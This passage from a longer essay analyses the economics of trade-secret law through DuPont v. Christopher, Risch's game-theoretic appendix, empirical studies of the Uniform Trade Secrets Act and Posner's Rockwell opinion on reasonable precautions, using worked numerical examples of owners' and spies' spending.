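The chance of theft stays at 5% only because of the curve in the example. On that curve, the benefit of spending another million dollars depends only on the current risk, so the owner always stops at the same risk. If the chance of theft were instead d × 0.5 ÷ (1 + x), the same change in the law would reduce spending from about $6.1 million to $2.2 million and the chance of theft from about 7% to 3%. Only half of the owner's gain would then be saved spending. The other half would be a lower expected loss from theft, to which the doubt about L would apply.

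A roof is different again, because a company either builds it or doesn't. Suppose a roof costs $10 million and prevents 98% of thefts. Without a legal deterrent, it cuts the risk of theft from 50% to 1% and saves $49 million in expected losses, so the owner builds it. If the law deters four-fifths of the risk (d = 0.2), the roof would cut the risk from 10% to 0.2% and save only $9.8 million, so the owner leaves the site open. The chance of theft is then 10%, ten times what it was with the roof and without the law. The owner is better off by only $1 million, because it saves $10 million on the roof but loses an average of $9 million more to thieves.

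These cases also qualify the prediction that a ban on theft raises y, the owner's spending against lawful loss. That spending becomes more worthwhile only if theft is rarer even after the owner has cut back on guards. On the curve in the table, theft is as common as before, so y would stay the same. In the roof example, theft becomes more common, so y would fall.

### The roof and the hired aeroplane

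The owner's formula leaves out what the spy spends. Friedman and colleagues add this when they return to *Christopher* and describe two kinds of waste. Without legal protection, companies in DuPont's position might spend too much on roofing their building sites, and their competitors would spend real resources on aeroplanes and pilots. Friedman and colleagues call the decision sensible because making the defendant liable gave both sides a reason to avoid this spending.

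Hiring the aeroplane wastes resources even if the theft only moves money from one company to another. Suppose a rival spends $1 million on spying to gain $10 million, and the owner loses the same amount. The gain and the loss cancel, but the fuel and the pilot's time have been used up. The rival would have been willing to spend almost $10 million on spying, and a cautious owner might have spent a similar amount to stop it.

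In *Christopher*, the roof must have been a far larger expense than the photography, since two local photographers and a small aeroplane could not have cost much. Most of the saving therefore depends on what DuPont and similar companies would have done if the Christophers had won.

The facts of the case are only weak evidence on this point. At the time of the flight, DuPont had no Texas ruling against aerial photography to rely on, yet it had not put a roof over the site. It may not have expected anyone to fly over, or it may have thought a roof would cost more than it was worth. A ruling for the Christophers might have shown other companies a cheap and lawful way to spy on a chemical company. Owners would then have had more reason to expect a plane, though some might still have taken the risk.

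Landes and Posner were more confident when they returned to the case in their 2003 book *The Economic Structure of Intellectual Property Law*, which has a chapter called *The Economics of Trade Secrecy Law*. They repeated that "there is no law of trade secrets". Lemley treats this phrase as surprising support for the legal scholar Robert Bone, who thinks trade-secret law is unjustified where it goes beyond contract and tort, as it did in *Christopher*. But Landes and Posner still defended the result, writing that a decision for the Christophers would have led companies in DuPont's position "to invest heavily in roofing their construction sites".

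The 1991 article suggested a way to test this prediction about how companies behave. Friedman and colleagues observed that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had weaker trade-secret laws than the United States, and proposed looking at how companies there had adapted. If the analysis was right, they expected those adaptations to involve higher information costs than the corresponding American practices.

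## Does legal protection really make firms spend less on secrecy?

Japan, one of the countries where Friedman and colleagues proposed to test their prediction, had no trade-secret statute until the early 1990s. According to Hideo Nakoshi, a writer on Japanese law whom Lemley cites, companies managed without one because many employees stayed for life, so few took secrets to a rival. People were also expected to trust each other so much that it was awkward to ask for a formal confidentiality agreement. Nakoshi thought these customs had made a statute unnecessary. He did not say that companies adopted them because they had no statute, which a supporter of the wasteful-precautions argument would need to show before counting lifetime employment as an expensive way to keep secrets.

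In his 2008 article, Lemley went further than Friedman and colleagues, arguing that trade-secret law, despite its name, makes companies less secretive. Their 1991 model had already implied that companies would spend less on guards. Lemley added that companies would also let more employees, suppliers and possible buyers see the information, because they could sue anyone who abused that access.

He calls this "disclosure", but the secret goes only to selected people who have to keep it, and the public may learn nothing. How one reads much of the evidence depends on whether "disclosure" means this kind of sharing or disclosure to the public.

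### Walls, lawsuits and partners

Lemley gives three reasons why private secrecy is inefficient. The simplest is that courts can often deal with the problem for less than a wall would cost, as he thinks they did for DuPont.

A company has to pay for physical protection for every secret, whether or not anyone tries to steal it, but goes to court only after a theft. Suppose a company has forty secrets and could protect each for $100,000, or $4 million in total. Lemley cites a 2007 survey in which the median cost of taking a large trade-secret case through trial was $1.75 million for each side. If the company forgoes the protection and has to sue over one theft, the two sides together spend $3.5 million, slightly less than the protection would have cost. If it has to sue over two, they spend $7 million. So the law is cheaper only if it deters nearly all the thieves, or if most disputes settle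 early.

A fence can also cost less per secret than a lawsuit because, as Lemley concedes in a footnote, one fence can protect many secrets. If a $1 million fence protected all forty, it would cost $25,000 per secret, which is less than one lawsuit. Lemley replies that this is less likely once secrets have been released to third parties, "as most of the good ones generally must be". His reply is right about a recipe that an outside factory has to follow, but it is weaker for a process that a company runs inside one building with its own staff.

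Lemley's main reason is that restrictions on staff and partners slow down the improvement and sale of inventions. A company that distrusts the courts may not show its process to an outside manufacturer who could run it more cheaply, or to a new engineer who could have improved it. Customers are also worse off because they wait longer for a better product. Lemley therefore says that Friedman, Landes and Posner can compare the cost of law with the cost of secrecy only if they count the costs to society as well as to the owner.

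In *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, Risch (2007) distinguishes "standard" from "non-standard" precautions. Standard precautions include fences, passwords, nondisclosure agreements and security cameras, and he expects companies to use at least some of them whatever the law is. Non-standard precautions include trusting only family members, restricting copying so tightly that the information becomes much less useful, and never letting anyone assemble the whole secret in one place. Risch thinks trade-secret law differs most from ordinary contract and tort law in its effect on non-standard precautions. If so, some of the largest savings would never appear in a security budget, because companies don't record the loss from hiring a less capable relative as a security expense.

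Risch also accepts that spies may succeed more often when owners relax their precautions, but he still thinks the law is worthwhile because both sides spend less.

### Arrow's information paradox

Lemley separately argues that the law leads people to share secrets, starting from a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a chemist finds a way to make paint dry in half the time and offers it to a manufacturer for $1 million. The manufacturer won't pay until it knows how the method works. But once the chemist has explained it, the manufacturer no longer needs to pay. Without legal protection, she may say nothing, even though the manufacturer could use the idea far better than she can.

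Trade-secret law lets the chemist explain the method in confidence and sue if the manufacturer uses it without paying. She could instead ask the manufacturer to sign a contract before the meeting, but it may refuse because it doesn't know what it would be promising not to use, and its own laboratory might already be working on the same method. Lemley notes that venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for refusing to sign nondisclosure agreements.

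Courts can help by inferring a duty of confidence when nobody signed a confidentiality agreement. In *Smith v. Dravo* (1953), a company learned another company's secrets while considering whether to buy it. The would-be buyer rejected the deal on 30 January, announced the next day that it would compete, and launched its product five days later. The court held it liable. Lemley approves of implied confidentiality in such negotiations but criticises the decision for also protecting the dimensions of shipping containers already on the market, which anyone could have measured.

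This solves only part of the problem, as Lemley says. A venture capitalist who openly refuses to promise secrecy may be hard to hold to an implied promise. Yet entrepreneurs still show their plans to venture capitalists, so something other than the law must be making some of these conversations possible, perhaps the investors' need for a good reputation. The paradox also differs from the problem of DuPont's roof, because an inventor who keeps quiet loses a sale but does not have to pay for guards.

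### Guilds, guards and breakfast cereal

Lemley says there is empirical evidence that companies overinvest in secrecy when the law does not protect them. The four examples he relies on differ a good deal in quality.

The oldest example is the medieval guilds, which developed technical knowledge and kept it from outsiders by severely limiting where workers could go and who could set up a competing business. Lemley attributes these restrictions to the absence of legal protection. But in another footnote he reports that by the Renaissance most European states had laws against using a guild's secret processes without permission, and that governments themselves restricted workers' movement. So for at least part of the guilds' history, strict secrecy and legal protection existed together. Guilds were also cartels, with good reason to keep out competitors even when there was no secret to protect,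 so we can't tell from their rules how much of the restriction was due to weak law.

Robert Sherwood's 1990 book on intellectual property and economic development is better evidence because he studied what companies did. In Mexico and Brazil, where trade secrets had little legal protection, he found companies that built walls, hired armed guards and preferred relatives to better-qualified strangers. Some were unwilling to contract out production even when the other company could have used the process more efficiently. This behavior closely matches what Friedman and colleagues predicted a year later.

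Sherwood's observations, at least in Lemley's account, don't include a comparison with similar companies under stronger law. Armed guards also deter ordinary robbers, and a family business may hire relatives for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Lemley adds that going to court in these countries might not have been practical "for a variety of reasons". If the courts were generally slow or unreliable, companies would have kept their guards even under a better trade-secret statute.

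The breakfast cereal example comes from *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 2006 book by the journalist Michael Pollan. He described cereal makers that went to great lengths to hide new products and ran their own machine shop instead of using outside specialists, to gain a few months' head start. An executive told him that recipes are not intellectual property. Lemley treats cereal as a product that the law doesn't protect, which is mistaken or at least oversimplified. The law protects an unreleased recipe from theft, though not from reverse engineering once the cereal is on sale, and a lawsuit would probably take longer than the few months that matter. The example therefore shows companies spending heavily on secrecy in a country that has trade-secret law, which is a problem for Lemley's argument.

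One of Risch's clients, a company with offices in the United States, told him that it had installed fingerprint scanners, special computer locks and equipment to scan outgoing email at its new development centre in China. It had also disabled the disc drives and allowed almost no internet access. The company did not use these measures in the United States, and Risch says the only reason for the difference was that it thought it couldn't enforce trade-secret rights in China.

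Comparing two sites of the same company avoids many of the problems with Sherwood's study, since the owners and the business are the same. But the company may also have expected more spying in China, and equipment is easier to install in a new building than in an old office. The comparison also relies entirely on what one client told its lawyer. Lemley's retelling describes "extraordinary amounts" of investment, but Risch says only that the measures were expensive.

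### What companies did when the law changed

American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times from 1981 onward, so economists can compare companies in a state that has just adopted it with companies in states that haven't yet. This is closer to an experiment than any of Lemley's examples. Little of this research existed when he wrote, and ten years later Levine and Sichelman still described empirical studies of trade secrecy as scant in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?* (2018).

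The best test of Lemley's point about internal restrictions is by Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach (2025), in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms*. They measured the share of a company's sites connected to its enterprise management system, the software that lets different parts of a business see one another's data. Connecting a site makes work easier to coordinate but gives more people the chance to leak something. After states adopted the Uniform Act, companies connected a larger share of their sites. The increase was greater among companies with more to lose from a leak, as one would expect if fear of leaks had been holding them back. They also found that the companies went on to make better decisions. These findings support Lemley's point, although a company that connects more sites may well spend more on computer security too.

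Gao, Wang and Yin (2023), in *The Benefits of Trade Secret Legal Protection*, came closer to the question of spending. They asked whether stronger protection let companies move money from guarding secrets to expanding their fixed capacity, such as factories. They studied a different legal change, the adoption by some state courts of the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to reveal the old employer's secrets.

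The study measured cost elasticity, which is how much a company's costs rise or fall when its sales do, rather than security budgets. A company with its own factory has a lower elasticity than one that hires contractors for each order, because it has to pay for the factory even when sales are poor. Elasticity fell in the states that adopted the doctrine, mainly among companies with trade secrets, and those companies also became more valuable.

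This result fits the idea that companies moved money from guards to factories, but it doesn't show that they did. Guards and vaults are also costs that hardly change with sales, so a company that only cut them would have a higher elasticity, not a lower one. The result suggests that companies added fixed capacity. They may have paid for it with savings on security, or they may have been more willing to invest because their engineers could no longer leave so easily.

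Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, observed companies' use of trade secrets directly in hydraulic fracturing, which forces fluid into underground rock to release oil and gas. Several states require companies to publish the ingredients of the fluid for each well, but let them withhold an ingredient if they can justify calling it a trade secret. The list for each well shows how many secret ingredients the company used, but not what they were.

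Cunningham and Kapacinskaite studied 47,500 fracturing wells in seven states between 2014 and 2018, before and after the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act should have mattered most in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where state law had been weaker. There, it raised the share of wells with a secret ingredient by 22 percentage points. Only about 11% of the wells were in those states, so some other event in one of them could have affected the result, though they checked other state policies on fracturing and found no sign of this. The effect was also stronger where a company had many rivals nearby or did little business with the customer, which suggests that fear of leaks was the reason.

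A fracturing company risks exposing its secret whenever it uses it, because its customers also hire its competitors. Greater use after 2016 is therefore good evidence for Lemley's view that the law makes owners less afraid to use their secrets. How much anyone gained is less clear. Wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average, but the Act had little effect on how much the secrets added to productivity. The public also lost information, because companies left more ingredients off lists that had previously disclosed most of them.

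### Research, patents and public disclosure

Other studies have looked for effects on research. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) followed American businesses from 1979 to 1998 and found that the Uniform Act was associated with more research spending at larger companies and in high-technology industries. The average pharmaceutical company spent 3.2% more, and the average maker of computers and office equipment spent 3.1% more. Makers of soaps and cleaners and makers of industrial machinery showed no significant change.

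These numbers are more relevant to Judge Goldberg's worry about inventiveness than to the cost of the roof. A company might do more research because it spends less on guards, or because it expects to lose fewer secrets.

*Secrecy and Patents* (2017), a second study by Png, found that the Uniform Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and with smaller reductions later. Png gave each manufacturer a score for the legal protection of its secrets, averaged over the states where it did research. States might have adopted the Act because of something that also affected patenting, so he used their adoption of three other uniform laws to help separate out the Act's effect.

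The drop in patents is a problem for Lemley's claim about disclosure, since a patent publishes the invention. He conceded that the law's effect was ambiguous for inventions that competitors can work out only with difficulty, such as a program's source code. Without trade-secret law, some owners would still have kept these secret, but others would have patented them. Lemley thought that allowing reverse engineering made trade-secret protection weak enough to keep the second group patenting. The drop suggests that, at least for a while, the protection was not weak enough to do so.

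Lemley could reply that the public lost little, because he doubts that patents teach anyone much. Many companies tell their engineers not to read patents. But Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* that stronger trade-secret protection disproportionately reduced patents on processes. In their simulations, the lost disclosure could have large effects on later inventions, though simulations can't show that these effects occurred.

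In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay compared inventors in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors elsewhere. They concluded from patent records that the doctrine harmed innovation. But a patent may be missing either because nobody made the invention or because the company kept it secret.

Companies also changed what they told investors:

- Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies that began to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and made up for it with other information. He measured this reliance from annual reports and later lawsuits, and used the adoption of the Uniform Act as a further test.
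- Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies revealed less about who their customers were after state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine.
- Li and Li (2020), in *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information*, found that managers issued earnings forecasts more often, and for periods further ahead, after the same change.

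These results are more consistent than they look. A customer list is usually more useful to a competitor than an earnings forecast, so companies seem to have withheld more of the information that would help competitors while publishing more of the rest. The evidence fits Lemley's theory fairly well for sharing information within a company and with its business partners, but mostly contradicts it for disclosure to the public.

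### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures what companies spent on guards, locks or network security before and after the law changed, which is the spending that the wasteful-precautions argument predicts will fall. Gao and colleagues infer a fall from patterns in other costs, and Risch's client provides a single anecdote in support. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true or how large the saving is.

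The effect of legal protection on secrecy spending would be hard to measure. Companies rarely publish their security budgets, and a guard who protects a formula also protects the laptops from theft, so the guard's wages are not purely a secrecy expense. A researcher would also have to estimate the cost of unusual precautions.

Spending on each secret could fall while total spending rose, because stronger law seems to lead companies to keep more secrets. The fracturing companies kept more, and *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets? (2026)* found that more companies in both manufacturing and services declared trade secrets after the 2016 Act. If a company spends 30% less on protecting each secret but has 50% more secrets, its total spending rises by 5%.

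## Can legal protection fail to stop the race between spies and guards?

In the 1991 model, an owner pays for guards and the chance of theft goes down. A real rival might respond by hiring a better aeroplane, which would give the owner a reason to spend more again, but the model leaves this response out. When each side keeps responding to the other, it is much harder to predict how a legal penalty will affect their spending.

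The legal scholar Robert Bone raised this problem in *A New Look at Trade Secret Law* in 1998. He used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to compare owners' precautions with and without trade-secret law. According to Risch, the comparison had no definite result. How much each side spends depends on the kind of protection and on how much an extra dollar achieves for the guard and for the spy.

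Bone also thought that the law adds costs. An owner has to discover a theft and then pay lawyers to prove it, and if this is too expensive, the owner may prefer to keep its guards. The threat of a penalty also gives spies a new reason to spend money on avoiding detection. For example, Bone predicted that start-ups would buy stolen information instead of hiring the employee who knew it, since a new employee is easier to notice.

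### An ordinary flight and a hidden one

An example with invented figures, far simpler than Bone's model, shows how the law can have opposite effects. A company is building a plant that exposes a secret. If a rival photographs the site, the company loses $10 million and the rival gains the same amount. The company first decides whether to build a roof, which would block every camera. The rival then sees whether there is a roof and decides whether to fly over the site. An ordinary flight costs $100,000, and a hidden one costs $2 million because it needs a higher-flying aircraft and a chain of middlemen.

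Under trade-secret law, a rival caught spying has to pay the company $10 million. The company always catches an ordinary flight, but it may miss a hidden one. The table shows the two sides' total spending on roofs and flights.

| Price of the roof | No trade-secret law | Law, 30% of hidden flights caught | Law, 90% of hidden flights caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million (roof) | $3 million (roof) | Nothing |
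| $8 million | $8 million (roof) | $2 million (hidden flight) | Nothing |
| $12 million | $0.1 million (ordinary flight) | $2 million (hidden flight) | Nothing |

Without the law, the company builds the $8 million roof to avoid losing $10 million. With the law, if 30% of hidden flights are caught, each one still earns the rival $5 million on average, after $2 million for the flight and $3 million in expected damages. The company expects to lose $7 million after damages, less than the roof would cost, so it leaves the site open. Total spending falls from $8 million to $2 million, but the theft takes place.

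With a $3 million roof, the same law changes nothing, because the company would still rather pay for the roof than lose $7 million. With a $12 million roof, the law increases the waste. No company would pay that much to save $10 million, so the law's only effect on spending is that the rival buys an expensive flight instead of a cheap one. Lawsuits would add an average of about $1 million in legal costs per hidden flight if each side paid $1.75 million, the median in the survey Lemley cites.

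If the company catches 90% of hidden flights, the rival loses money by flying, so even a cheap roof isn't worth building. The law's effect is therefore uncertain largely because it is unclear how often owners catch spies.

In later theoretical work, the answer also depends on circumstances. Franzoni and Kaushik (2015), in *The optimal scope of trade secrets law*, modelled a "secrecy contest" in which an innovator pays to protect its knowledge and a rival pays to discover it. In their model, the law makes a leak less likely for any given effort by the two sides, and how far the law should reach depends on market structure and the cost of the firms' efforts.

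### After the ruling

Lichtman (2004), in *How the Law Responds to Self-Help*, uses the facts of *Christopher* to describe the race. DuPont pays for guards and a fence, and a competitor hires an aeroplane. DuPont responds with a tarpaulin and perhaps radar, and the competitor returns with satellite images and a heat-sensitive camera. Lichtman thinks the court used trade-secret law to avoid this race.

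Lichtman doubts that the ruling stopped the race. He suspects that the competitor, after losing the case, would have looked for a faster or higher-flying aeroplane that DuPont was less likely to notice. Risch's summary of this doubt includes the satellite, but Lichtman's version is more modest and easier to believe, because flying higher is a small change for someone who is already hiring an aeroplane. The competitor already had its photographs, so Lichtman's doubt applies to the next spy.

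Lichtman also describes a race at Wrigley Field, the Chicago Cubs' baseball stadium. Owners of nearby buildings sold seats on their roofs, so the team put up a canvas screen. The owners planned to raise the seats, and according to rumour the team was considering a giant balloon to block the view. Lichtman, who advised the team, thinks a quick court ruling would only have moved the fight to lobbying city officials and winning over the public. The two sides ended the race in 2004 by agreeing to share profits.

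They could have saved the cost of the canvas by making this deal earlier. Lichtman reads Bone's model as showing that foreseeing such a race probably does little to reduce companies' total spending.

Lichtman doesn't conclude that the law is useless, since moving a race can be worthwhile if the new contest wastes less than the old one. He also thinks that a few races do some good. When record companies fought online music copying by filling file-sharing networks with decoys, they wasted bandwidth, but he believes the fight also drew many young people into designing better networks. Covering DuPont's methanol plant with a tarpaulin probably wouldn't have had a similar benefit.

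### What else a rival can do

Risch calls these points valid and says they need empirical study, but he thinks the critics overlook the rival's other choices. A company that wants a competitor's process can study the product, do its own research or ask for a licence. A law that punishes only theft makes these alternatives more attractive, as Friedman and colleagues had noted of reverse engineering.

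In the example above, suppose the rival could develop the process itself for $4 million. Without the law, it would still spy, because an ordinary flight earns it $9.9 million and research earns only $6 million. With the law, and a 30% chance of getting caught, a hidden flight earns only $5 million, so the rival chooses research.

This answers the worry about concealment, but it doesn't necessarily reduce waste. The rival now spends $4 million rediscovering what the owner already knows, which is more than the hidden flight would have cost. Risch admits that such research may duplicate existing work. He hopes it will also lead to new inventions, and the saving in this case depends on whether it does.

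Risch also expects owners to shift money from prevention to detection. A company might buy fewer locks and keep better records of who opened which files. If the same budget then catches more spies, concealment becomes a worse investment. He adds that a jury is likely to see elaborate concealment as evidence of guilt, and that a wilful thief may have to pay the owner's legal fees. But neither can happen until the owner finds the thief. If concealment is the problem, Risch thinks raising the penalty for it makes more sense than weakening the law.

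Risch's argument is strongest for former employees. An engineer can usually take a secret easily, so there is little race to begin with, while guarding against one's own staff can slow down the whole company. If the engineer's new employer launches a competing product suspiciously soon, the owner has a reason to sue. Risch doubts Bone's prediction that start-ups would buy the information instead, because they usually want the engineer's expertise as well as the secret.

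Bone also warned that companies would bring weak claims to harass competitors. Risch replies that courts could demand better precautions and make the losing side pay for baseless suits. In any case, a company that wants to harass a competitor could sue its former employees for breach of contract.

Finally, Risch argues that the law doesn't have to work everywhere. Owners whose thieves are hard to detect can keep paying for guards, while others rely on the courts. He thinks this is better than making everybody spend more on protection, and that some reduction in waste may be enough to justify the law. But the $12 million roof shows that the law can also increase waste, so the savings in some industries have to exceed the extra concealment and legal costs in others.

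### A secret worth $1,000

Risch works through his argument with numbers in an appendix. A secret is worth $1,000 to its owner if nobody else has it. If a competitor gets it too, it is worth $500 to each of them, so a theft moves $500 from the owner to the competitor without creating any value.

Each side can spend $50, $100 or $150. The owner spends it on protection and detection, and the competitor on spying and avoiding detection. Risch assigns a probability of theft to each combination. If both spend $50, the probability is 40%. It falls to 5% if the owner spends $150 and the competitor $50, and rises to 90% if those amounts are reversed.

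Without trade-secret law, each side does best by spending $150, whatever the other does. The chance of theft is then 55%, so the competitor can expect to gain $275, or $125 after subtracting what it spent. Risch subtracts the $150 twice and so writes that the competitor doesn't recoup its costs. The owner can expect to end up with $575. Together they can expect $700 from a secret worth $1,000, because they spent the other $300 on spying and guarding.

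Risch then adds a chance that the owner discovers the theft, wins in court and recovers its $500. He assumes this chance jumps when the owner spends $100, which he treats as the reasonable precautions a court would expect. If the competitor also spends $100, for instance, the chance of recovery is 80%, compared with 40% if the owner had spent only $50. When the owner spends $100, the competitor now loses money however much it spends, so it doesn't try. Total spending falls from $300 to $100.

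The owner's $100 of spending deters the competitor only if the competitor knows about it. An owner who was sure that nobody was spying would do better to cut its spending to $50. A competitor who guessed this would spend $150 and expect to make $120. The owner would then want to spend $150, the competitor would stay away, and the owner could cut back again. A visible fence avoids this problem, but a hidden camera may not.

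Risch next supposes that the competitor would gain $800 from the secret, while damages still cover only the owner's $500. He calls the result unclear, but on his figures the competitor does best by spending $150 whatever the owner does, and the owner's best response is also to spend $150. They would spend the same amounts without the law, whose only effect here is to move an average of $220 from the competitor to the owner.

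He then adds legal fees of $200 for each side, and finally requires a competitor that loses in court to hand over its whole gain. The table gives the results, assuming the competitor can see what the owner spends and can decide not to spy.

| Legal rule | Competitor's gain from the secret | Owner spends | Competitor spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-secret law | $500 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
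| Damages for the owner's loss | $500 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Damages for the owner's loss | $800 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| The same damages, plus legal fees | $800 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Competitor's whole gain, plus legal fees | $800 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

These results support taking away a thief's profits. According to Risch, Lemley opposes this remedy in intellectual property law because compensating owners for their losses already gives them enough reason to create. Risch replies that trade-secret law is mainly meant to discourage spending on theft and protection. A competitor that can pay for the owner's loss and still make a profit has good reason to keep spying.

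The results also depend heavily on the high chances of recovery that Risch assumes. In the simpler case, the competitor gains $500 and pays damages for the owner's loss. If every chance of recovery is half as large, the competitor again does best by spending $150 whatever the owner does, so the owner spends $150 too. The saving disappears, at least with only three levels of spending to choose from. Risch suggests that readers change his assumptions in this way, but his claim that the law tends to push spending down regardless is too strong.

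### Who has to prove it?

In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014), Bone argued that broad protection for secrets could be desirable only if its benefits to society exceeded its costs, and that nobody had enough evidence to tell whether they did. *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018), a post on the law blog Written Description, quotes his view of arguments that the law slows the race between spies and owners: "none of the more recent arguments add all that much to the analysis". He complained that some simply repeated the benefit without dealing with the costs of detection and litigation.

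This would be only partly fair as a criticism of Risch. His appendix includes both costs, but he chose the numbers himself, and his main evidence that owners really spend less is the story of his client's office in China.

Risch had already agreed that more evidence was needed, so he and Bone mainly disagree about what to do without it. Bone thinks defenders of the law have to justify it. Risch suggests that critics may have to make the case against it, because courts may develop efficient rules over time and have seen how people behaved in thousands of trade-secret cases. Bone replies that trade-secret law is too young to be presumed efficient. Judges also see only the disputes that reach them, so their experience doesn't show them when someone decided not to spy or a company decided not to build a roof.

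The question matters more to Risch's defence than it did to Judge Goldberg's, which relied partly on the incentive to invent. Risch thinks trade-secret law adds little to that incentive, since companies would keep their secrets anyway. If the law doesn't reduce spending by owners and spies, it loses what he considers its main economic benefit.

### When a penalty can replace a roof

The examples and the two sides' arguments point to five conditions under which the wasteful-precautions argument holds:

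- The owner detects the theft. DuPont noticed the Christophers' aeroplane but might have missed one that flew higher.
- The owner can identify the thief. DuPont identified the photographers, but their client stayed anonymous.
- A court can reach the thief. Lichtman describes the results of a US law against breaking copy protection as disappointing, because hackers are hard to identify, often work abroad and rarely have enough money to pay a judgment.
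- The penalty exceeds the gain, even after the thief allows for the chance of escaping it.
- The rival has a lawful alternative, such as reverse engineering or its own research.

The last condition is less strict than the others, since a large enough penalty can deter a rival that has no alternative. A rival that cares only about money will not spy if:

chance of having to pay × penalty > gain from the theft − cost of spying − profit from the best lawful alternative

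Suppose an owner detects 80% of thefts, identifies the thief in 70% of those cases and can collect from half of the thieves it identifies. The chance that a thief pays is 28%. If the theft would bring a rival $10 million, spying costs $1 million and the rival has no lawful alternative, the penalty must exceed about $32 million to deter the theft. If the owner also lost $10 million, the highest award for a wilful and malicious theft would be $30 million, which is not quite enough without legal fees or a criminal fine. But if the rival could earn $4 million from its own research instead, a penalty of about $18 million would be enough.

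## How much precaution do courts require, and what would that mean for model weights?

The owner must show that it took reasonable precautions before a thief has to pay anything. If courts required enough precaution, an owner like DuPont would have to build the roof anyway, and the law would save nothing. Posner had to decide how much precaution to require when he wrote the opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 appeal. His article with Friedman and Landes came out the same year. WIPO reproduces the opinion in full.

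Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and sold replacement parts for them. It often hired outside machine shops to make the parts and had to give each shop a drawing with the part's dimensions, materials and method of manufacture. Rockwell believed that nobody could work out all of this from the part itself.

Two former Rockwell employees, Fleck and Peloso, went to work for DEV, a competitor, and Fleck became its president. Rockwell had fired Peloso because a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued, it discovered that DEV had 100 of its drawings. DEV claimed it had got them lawfully from Rockwell's customers or machine shops, but could not show which ones.

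Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault that only authorised employees could enter. Its 200 engineers had to sign out each drawing, and both they and the machine shops signed confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell let shops keep theirs after finishing an order, or even after bidding for a job and losing. As a result, tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault. The trial judge decided that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret, and ruled for DEV without a trial.

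### Why Posner wanted some precautions

Posner reversed the ruling, but he thought it easy to see why the law requires precautions. He saw them partly as evidence of theft. Rockwell couldn't prove directly that Fleck and Peloso had stolen the drawings. But if Rockwell had guarded the drawings well, DEV was unlikely to have obtained them honestly, and a jury could infer wrongdoing.

Posner also treated precautions as evidence that a secret is valuable. If a company had spent only "paltry resources" on protecting its drawings, the drawings probably weren't worth much, and he asked why courts, which are expensive to run, should help the company.

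This inference fits badly with the wasteful-precautions argument, because low spending to protect a very valuable secret could mean that the law is working as Friedman, Landes and Posner said it should.

Posner's other reason was that damages would be a windfall for an owner who had let its secret out. If Rockwell had given the drawings to its customers without asking them to keep them confidential, DEV could have got them from a customer, and Rockwell would have lost the same sales without having any claim. In Posner's view, Rockwell should not then collect damages just because DEV had stolen the drawings instead. He compared this to punishing someone for stealing property that its owner had in fact abandoned.

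The comparison works well for an owner whose carelessness has let the secret out, but less well for one who was careless and lucky enough that it hasn't leaked, because a competitor still has no lawful way to get it.

### A test of costs and benefits

Rockwell could have done more, and Posner asked whether the extra security would have been worth the cost, including indirect costs. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers might have had to share a single drawing, and the company might have had to make all its parts itself. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Whether more security is worth the cost depends on how the particular industry works, so he thought a judge could decide the question without a trial only in an extreme case. He sent the dispute back to the lower court.

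He did not say whether a court should count the law's deterrence of thieves when it measures the benefit of a precaution. In the earlier example of a $100 million secret, the owner's best choice was to spend $11.5 million on guards if the law deterred nobody, and $3.5 million if it removed four-fifths of the risk. Requiring the owner to spend $11.5 million would wipe out the saving on guards, while requiring $3.5 million would demand only what the owner would have spent anyway.

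Posner probably had something like the lower figure in mind. Near the end of the opinion, he warned that companies would invent less if the law protected only owners who took "extravagant, productivity-impairing measures". Goldberg had expressed the same worry about requiring DuPont to build a roof over its unfinished plant.

If the requirement asks only for what a sensible owner would do anyway, it is unclear why courts need it. Kitch had already doubted that it made sense except as evidence that a secret existed, and Lemley agrees. Lemley thinks the requirement comes from an old tort rule that denied compensation to victims who were partly to blame. He believes trade-secret law should reduce spending on secrecy, so he sees no reason for the law to set a minimum level of precaution.

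Lemley accepts that precautions can be useful evidence, but points out that companies regularly stamp "secret" on things that aren't. Precautions can also warn people that they are about to take somebody's secret, but Lemley thinks courts could deal with innocent mistakes more directly by asking what the defendant knew. He prefers the *Restatement of Torts*, which treats precautions as one piece of evidence among several, to the Uniform Act, which makes them a condition of protection.

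Lemley does defend the requirement that the information actually be secret. Without it, he argues, people would be afraid to use any idea they had not developed themselves. In one case he criticises, a Texas court protected recordings of bird calls that were already on public sale, because the owner had worked hard to collect them. Keeping public information free to use is a good reason to require secrecy, but it doesn't explain why an owner must also prove that it took precautions.

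Lemley does not consider an economic reason for requiring at least cheap precautions. An owner deciding whether to buy a $1,000 lock will count its own legal costs if something goes wrong, but not those of the court or the other side. If the other side's costs are $1.75 million, the median for a large case that goes to trial, the lock could be well worth buying for society as a whole even if the owner would rather do without it. This would justify requiring locks and passwords, but not a roof over DuPont's unfinished plant.

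### *Christopher* after 1970

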